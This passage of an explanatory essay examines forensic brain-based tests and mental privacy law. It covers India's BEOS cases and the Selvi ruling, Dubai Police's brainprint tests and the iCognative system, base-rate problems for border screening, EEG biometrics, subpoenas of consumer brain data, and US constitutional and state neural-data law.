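Brain fingerprinting and related P300 tests have a better record than BEOS. Murphy and Rissman describe a substantial body of research in which accuracy often exceeds 90%, though a handful of groups did most of it, and results from laboratory volunteers may not hold for police suspects. These results don't carry over to BEOS, which uses different statements and claims to detect something else.

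### What the Supreme Court decided

Indian courts varied in how they treated BEOS even before Sharma's trial. In 2006 a judge in Gujarat, the other state where prosecutors had a BEOS laboratory, declined to accept a result as "concluded proof" but allowed it to corroborate evidence that was already solid. Foreign police forces were also interested in the technology, and Indian officials told Giridharadas that visitors from Israel, Singapore and other countries had come to see the laboratories.

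In May 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that nobody may force a person to undergo a polygraph, a brain test or narcoanalysis, in which police question a sedated suspect. The court held that compulsion violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty.

Under *Selvi*, the results of even a voluntary test are not evidence by themselves, because the suspect has no conscious control over the responses. But prosecutors may use material that the police discover with the help of a voluntary test. If a suspect under sedation reveals where a weapon is buried and the police dig it up, a court can consider the weapon. Summaries of *Selvi* often omit these rules. *Memory Evidence*, which outlines a session with Murphy, and the Carnegie Council both describe it as a ruling against tests without consent, which might suggest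 that a consenting suspect's results are admissible.

This exception suits narcoanalysis better than BEOS. A sedated suspect may tell the police something new, whereas BEOS can only register a reaction to statements the police have written. Investigators could still read out a list of possible hiding places and search wherever the response was strongest.

Under these rules the Pune court could not have relied on Sharma's BEOS result as proof of experiential knowledge, even though she had agreed to the test. *Selvi* therefore counts against Farahany's broader claim that the law offers the brain little protection. Thirteen years before her book appeared, India's Supreme Court had barred forced brain tests and kept the results of voluntary ones out of evidence.

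Officials remained enthusiastic about such techniques after the ruling. The India Forum (2023) recounts that in the 2020 Hathras rape case, the government of Uttar Pradesh announced narcoanalysis for the accused and even for the victim's family. The same article reports that a forensic laboratory in Ahmedabad tested more than 11,500 suspects between 1973 and 2014, though most of that period was before *Selvi*.

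In June 2025 the Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar*. At a bail hearing, a High Court had accepted an investigator's plan to carry out narcoanalysis on all the accused. The Supreme Court set aside the High Court's order as contrary to *Selvi*. It added that a voluntary test cannot be the sole basis for a conviction, and that an accused person may request a test at a suitable stage of the trial but has no absolute right to one.

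These later cases show that officials still seek tests that *Selvi* restricted, but the cases involve a drug rather than brain data. They are poor evidence of how often Indian police use BEOS today, which is much harder to establish.

### Consent in custody

Since *Selvi*, the lawfulness of a test has depended on the suspect's consent, so it matters why suspects agree. Forensic investigators who run the tests told Giridharadas that many suspects agree because they assume it will spare them an aggressive police interrogation. A suspect who accepts an hour in an electrode cap to avoid a beating is acting reasonably but has hardly consented freely.

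Sharma's reported motive was different. She wanted to clear her name, but this kind of test is badly suited to proving innocence. Murphy and Rissman explain that the absence of a response doesn't show that a person never had the experience, because the brain may never have stored the memory or may have lost it since. So a suspect who takes the test can easily incriminate herself but can do little to exonerate herself. She would need to know this to give informed consent. She would also need to know how often the test is wrong, and nobody could have told Sharma that.

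*Selvi* does add some protection. The court endorsed guidelines under which a suspect must have access to a lawyer and must consent before a magistrate, not just to the police. This makes it harder for officers to invent consent or extract it on the spot, but it does less to protect a suspect who expects to go back to the same officers after refusing.

Consenting to a brain test also commits a suspect to more than consenting to an interview does. A suspect in an interview can answer one question and refuse the next. Once Sharma had put on the cap, she could not choose which statements her brain would respond to, and staying silent did not protect her.

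## Police in Dubai, border checks and the limits set by law

Farahany told 80,000 Hours that police in the United Arab Emirates have "apparently" used EEG interrogation to obtain murder convictions, and that officers require suspects to take the test. Dubai Police have used such a test in at least two murder investigations, and a suspect in one of them confessed, but the press coverage contains no report of a conviction or of a court relying on the test.

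The first case was a murder in a warehouse. Police showed the people who worked there pictures related to the crime, and one person's brain emitted "strong waves" at the sight of a tool used in the murder, according to Gulf Today (2021). Lieutenant Colonel Muhammad Issa Al Hammadi, who directs the criminology department, told the newspaper that experts had chosen pictures that only someone present or involved would recognise. The culprit confessed and explained how he had planned the crime. 虎嗅网 gives a more dramatic account of what seems to be the same case. In its version, police showed a murder suspect a picture of the weapon, his brainwaves spiked, and he reportedly confessed as soon as they confronted him with the data.

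The confession makes it more likely that the police found the right man, but it is weak evidence that the test works. A guilty suspect who believes a machine has read his memory may confess even if the machine doesn't work. An innocent suspect may also confess if he thinks nobody will believe him any more. The confession would be stronger evidence if it included details that the police did not yet know and could check, but neither account mentions any.

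A recognition test is also difficult to use for a murder in a warehouse, because the people who work there know its tools and layout, and whoever found the body would recognise the scene. Police could have reduced the problem by mixing pictures of the murder weapon with pictures of similar tools from the same building, but neither account describes the comparison pictures.

### What the Dubai test can prove

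Al Amir reports in *Brain fingerprinting*, an article for the Emirati newspaper The National, that police ran nearly 40 mock crimes before using the test in two real murder cases. In both cases, the software indicated that the suspects knew something about the crime. Captain Rashid Al Mansoori, who heads the force's behaviour and personality assessment section, acknowledged that this does not establish guilt. Police send the results to prosecutors, and the judge decides whether the suspect is guilty.

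Al Mansoori also contradicted Farahany on whether suspects are forced to take the test. He said that the prosecution must approve each test and that "nothing is done without the suspect's consent". This is the police's own account, and the warehouse case suggests such consent may mean little. If officers ask every worker to take a test, anyone who refuses becomes the obvious suspect.

By 2025 the police had adopted the "brainprint" as evidence that a suspect was at the crime scene, though not as direct evidence of the crime itself, according to Gulf Today's *Dubai Police adopt 'brainprint' as evidence* (2025). But a person can recognise a place from an earlier visit or a photograph, so recognition does not prove that they were there during the crime. It is unclear how judges view this evidence. When the test was new, Al Amir noted in *Dubai Police use 'brain fingerprint' technology to help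 snare criminals* that nobody yet knew whether a Dubai court would admit a confession obtained with its help. The country still has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to AI Justice Atlas' *United Arab Emirates* (2026), so admissibility may depend on ordinary rules of evidence.

The accuracy claims are hard to believe. Al Amir repeats the claims that several US federal agencies tested the device and found it more than 99% accurate, and that nobody has ever beaten the test despite a $100,000 reward. These claims appear to come from Lawrence Farwell, the American promoter of brain fingerprinting. When congressional auditors surveyed the CIA, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department in 2001, all four said the technique was not particularly applicable to their work. An FBI official added that Farwell's research did not meet the bureau's standards. Levi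 Pulkkinen recounts this in a GeekWire article that the newsletter Targeted Massachusetts reposted. People can also trick the test, according to a World Economic Forum article (2017).

Dubai's own trials can't settle the matter, because Al Amir gives no error rate for the mock crimes and there were only 40 of them. Even if police tested one person in each and got every result right, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

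### The maker of the system

虎嗅网 identifies the Dubai system as iCognative, a product of the Massachusetts company Brainwave Science. Neither Gulf Today nor Al Amir names the manufacturer, but the identification is plausible because Al Amir reports that the device came from the United States, and Pulkkinen describes a lawsuit between Brainwave Science and a company it had contracted to sell its services in the Emirates. Brainwave Science (2021) said in a January press release that many foreign government security agencies, which it did not name, had adopted iCognative.

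If Dubai does use iCognative, Farwell's results may not apply to it. Farwell helped found Brainwave Science, fell out with his partners in 2016 and then accused the company of selling "counterfeit" brain fingerprinting that no peer-reviewed study had tested. He is not a neutral source, and the company later announced that he had apologised for "deceitful" conduct, after injunctions and $1,125,000 in punitive damages against him. But a buyer would still need an error rate for this product, and the company's press release only lists eminent advisers, including J. Peter Rosenfeld, who had criticised both Farwell's work and BEOS.

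Farahany told the Carnegie Council that US police have made little use of this technology, but that it has been exported and many foreign forces use some version of it. Her remark to Connecticut Public that the science is "dubious, but it's happening" describes Dubai better than her statement about convictions does.

### Lie detection at borders

Farahany has been writing about brain sensors at checkpoints since at least 2008, when she published an opinion piece in The Washington Post, which Vanderbilt University reprinted as *The government is trying to wrap its mind around yours* (2008). She cited a 2002 report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that NASA wanted to put sensors in airport gates to pick up signals from passengers' brains. Scientists scoffed, because EEG electrodes have to touch the scalp. She acknowledged the objection but thought remote detection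 was a matter of "when, not if". The headbands and earbuds in her 2023 book still have to touch the wearer's head.

She was more cautious about lie detection itself. She wrote that most brain-based tests assume lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so they may miss sociopaths and people who believe their own falsehoods.

No border agency is publicly known to test travellers' honesty with EEG. The closest example is an advertisement, Brainwave Science's *Ensure border safety and security*, which promotes iCognative as a way for border officers to identify people with "malicious intent". The claim is strange because iCognative is a recognition test, which needs a secret that only guilty people would know. Detectives can take one from a crime scene, but border officers screening strangers usually have no crime to ask about. Farahany's example of a probe is the name of a terrorist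 whom the suspect has no reason to know. This could work for a specific plot, though a journalist or a cousin of the terrorist might recognise the name too.

The lie detectors that governments have tried at borders do not record brain activity. iBorderCtrl looks for signs of deception in travellers' faces, and AVATAR, an American system, analyses faces and voices. The European Commission announced trials of iBorderCtrl in Hungary, Greece and Latvia as part of a $5.2 million project, according to a blog post by the VPN company Private Internet Access. Farahany could still object to both systems, since she wants mental privacy to protect mental states as well as brain recordings.

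An accurate EEG test would also fail at a border, because so few travellers are guilty of anything it could detect. Suppose that 1,000,000 people pass through an airport and 10 of them have guilty knowledge of a plot. A test that is right 95% of the time for both guilty and innocent people would catch 9 or 10 of the guilty. It would also flag 5% of the 999,990 innocent travellers, or about 50,000 people, so only about one in 5,300 of the people flagged would be guilty. For even half of them to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 innocent travellers.

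Testing the 50,000 again would help only if the second test produced different errors from the first, but someone who recognised a name from the news would recognise it both times.

The same test would do much better in a warehouse where one of ten workers is the killer. On average, it would flag 0.95 guilty people and 0.45 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be guilty. That might justify further investigation, but it is nowhere near enough to convict anyone.

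### Brain biometrics

Border officers check identity far more often than honesty, and Farahany expects brain data to be used for identity checks too. In *Who's excited to have their brainwaves scanned as a personal ID?*, an excerpt from her book published by Engadget, Farahany (2023) argues that once many people wear neural devices, adding brain activity to national identification systems is "a near-term reality". These systems give each person a number, which governments use for border checks, job screening and health care. Most already include a photograph, and governments have been adding other biometrics. US Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition before boarding.

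Farahany's evidence that governments will next use brain data to identify people is mostly about research funding. The US Department of Defense funded SPARK Neuro, a New York company working on a system that combines EEG with facial recognition, eye tracking and sweat measurements. She says China is also investing heavily. Neither example involves a national identity system, and military researchers may only want a better way to control access to secure buildings.

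The technology works on a small scale. Farahany cites an Australian study in which Jinani Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues played songs to 20 volunteers wearing Muse headsets, a consumer EEG device with four channels. Software correctly identified the listener from the EEG 98.39% of the time when the volunteers heard a popular English song and 99.46% of the time when they heard their own favourites. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The first figure is more informative because everyone heard the same song. With the favourites, the software may partly have been distinguishing between songs rather than people.

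Farahany acknowledges that most such studies are small and that the results may not hold for billions of people. She explained to 80,000 Hours why this matters. Authentication compares a new recording with the one on file for the person someone claims to be, while identification searches everyone on file to work out who someone is. If software wrongly matches two people once in every 10,000 comparisons, an impostor has a one in 10,000 chance of unlocking a stranger's phone. But a search through a billion records would produce about 100,000 false matches.

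Farahany told the interviewer that nobody yet knows whether brain patterns are unique across the whole population. The first chapter of her book, *The Last Fortress*, published by Macmillan, goes further and suggests that they "may be even more unique than our fingerprints". Her statement in the interview is more reliable, since no study of 20 or 30 people could support the comparison with fingerprints.

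A person whose brain password is a song sung silently can switch to another song if thieves copy it, whereas a copied fingerprint can't be replaced. But this flexibility makes brain biometrics awkward for national identification, because a person who did not want to be recognised could sing the wrong song. A government would need a pattern that stays the same for years and does not depend on cooperation. Farahany reports progress in telling people apart by their brain activity at rest, which would come closer, but again only in small groups.

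Farahany worries more about the data that people would hand over along with the password. A headset that unlocks a phone could keep recording while its owner reads a political advertisement. She compares this to showing a friend one page of a diary and later learning that the friend has copied the whole book. A company could search the stored recordings for signs of Alzheimer's disease, for example.

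### Subpoenas and the brain alibi

Police can ask for those recordings too. Farahany compares them to fitness tracker data, which police already subpoena from companies. 虎嗅网 reports that the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, examined 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all but one had unrestricted access to their users' brain data. Two-thirds could share the data with third parties.

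Her main example is a defendant who wanted investigators to see his brain data. He had epilepsy and electrodes implanted in his brain. When the authorities accused him of a violent assault, he asked the company for his recordings to show that he had been having a seizure at the time. Farahany told 80,000 Hours that she had read about the case in MIT Technology Review and contacted the woman who had described it at a conference, but had not been able to verify it. She didn't mention this on Connecticut Public, where she called the recording "literally" a brain alibi.

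If the case is real, it is a much better use of brain data than the tests in Dubai. EEG is good at detecting seizures, and the device would have recorded the brain at the time of the alleged assault, not weeks later in a police station. But prosecutors could use the same kind of recording to convict another patient by showing that there was no seizure, and that patient can't switch off the implant without giving up the treatment.

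### What the US Constitution protects

Farahany set out her view of American law in two articles from 2012. *Incriminating Thoughts* is about the Fifth Amendment, which prevents the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. Courts apply it to testimony but not to physical evidence, so police may compel a blood sample but not a confession. Farahany argued that brain evidence does not fit this division and proposed four categories instead: identifying evidence, such as a fingerprint; automatic evidence, which the body produces without conscious thought; memorialized evidence, such as a diary or a memory; and uttered evidence, meaning responses a person expresses aloud or silently. Brain fingerprinting is hard to place even in this scheme, because examiners use an automatic response to detect a memory.

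*Searching Secrets* is about the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts tend to treat information like the contents of a closed box, protected because someone has concealed it. Farahany suggested borrowing from intellectual property law, which also considers who created the information. Under that approach, a person would presumably have a stronger claim to a sentence composed in the mind than to an involuntary reaction, although the reaction is what the police can record.

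Francis Shen, a law professor, calls such worries a "mental privacy panic" and argues that existing law protects people better than alarmed accounts suggest (Shen 2013). He also points out that neuroscience in the courtroom is not new, citing the history of EEG evidence about epilepsy. This history makes the brain alibi look less revolutionary. The new element is a device that happened to be recording at the time of the alleged crime.

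American case law gives Shen considerable support on tests that police compel. In *Schmerber v. California*, the 1966 decision that allowed compulsory blood samples, the Supreme Court suggested that forcing someone to take a lie detector test could violate the Fifth Amendment, even though the machine measures only bodily reactions. A P300 test is more like a lie detector than a blood sample because examiners use it to find out what a suspect knows. The rules of evidence are another obstacle, as judges have typically discounted EEG-based investigations because scientists do not generally accept them, according to research by Calvin Kraft and James Giordano that Pulkkinen cites. Still, the U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on a compelled brain test, though India's did in *Selvi*.

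Shen's argument is weaker for recordings that companies already hold. The Fifth Amendment offers little protection there, because nobody forced the customer to make the recording. Courts have also long held that people lose much of their Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, when it required a warrant for records of where a person's phone had been. A court could reason that a month of brain recordings is at least as revealing as a month of locations, but the law on this is not settled.

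### Neural-data laws and the UNESCO recommendation

The new consumer privacy laws in Colorado and California do little to fill this gap, because they regulate businesses, not police, and let a business comply with a subpoena. Colorado's law also covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so it might apply to a brain password but not to a headband that scores attention. Both laws can help indirectly, since police can't subpoena a recording that a customer has had deleted. Chile's constitutional amendment goes further in principle, because a constitution also binds the state.

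Farahany co-chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. The recommendation advises against non-therapeutic use on children and calls for explicit consent and transparency at work. It therefore addresses the headbands in Jinhua and the sensor caps in Chinese factories fairly directly. But a UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty, and a suspect in Dubai could not use it to block a test.

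She also chairs a study committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model statutes for US states. The committee is working on a proposal for how states should regulate neural privacy, according to The Record. A model statute could require police to get a warrant before they obtain brain recordings from a company, which the Colorado and California laws do not. Each state legislature would decide whether to adopt it.
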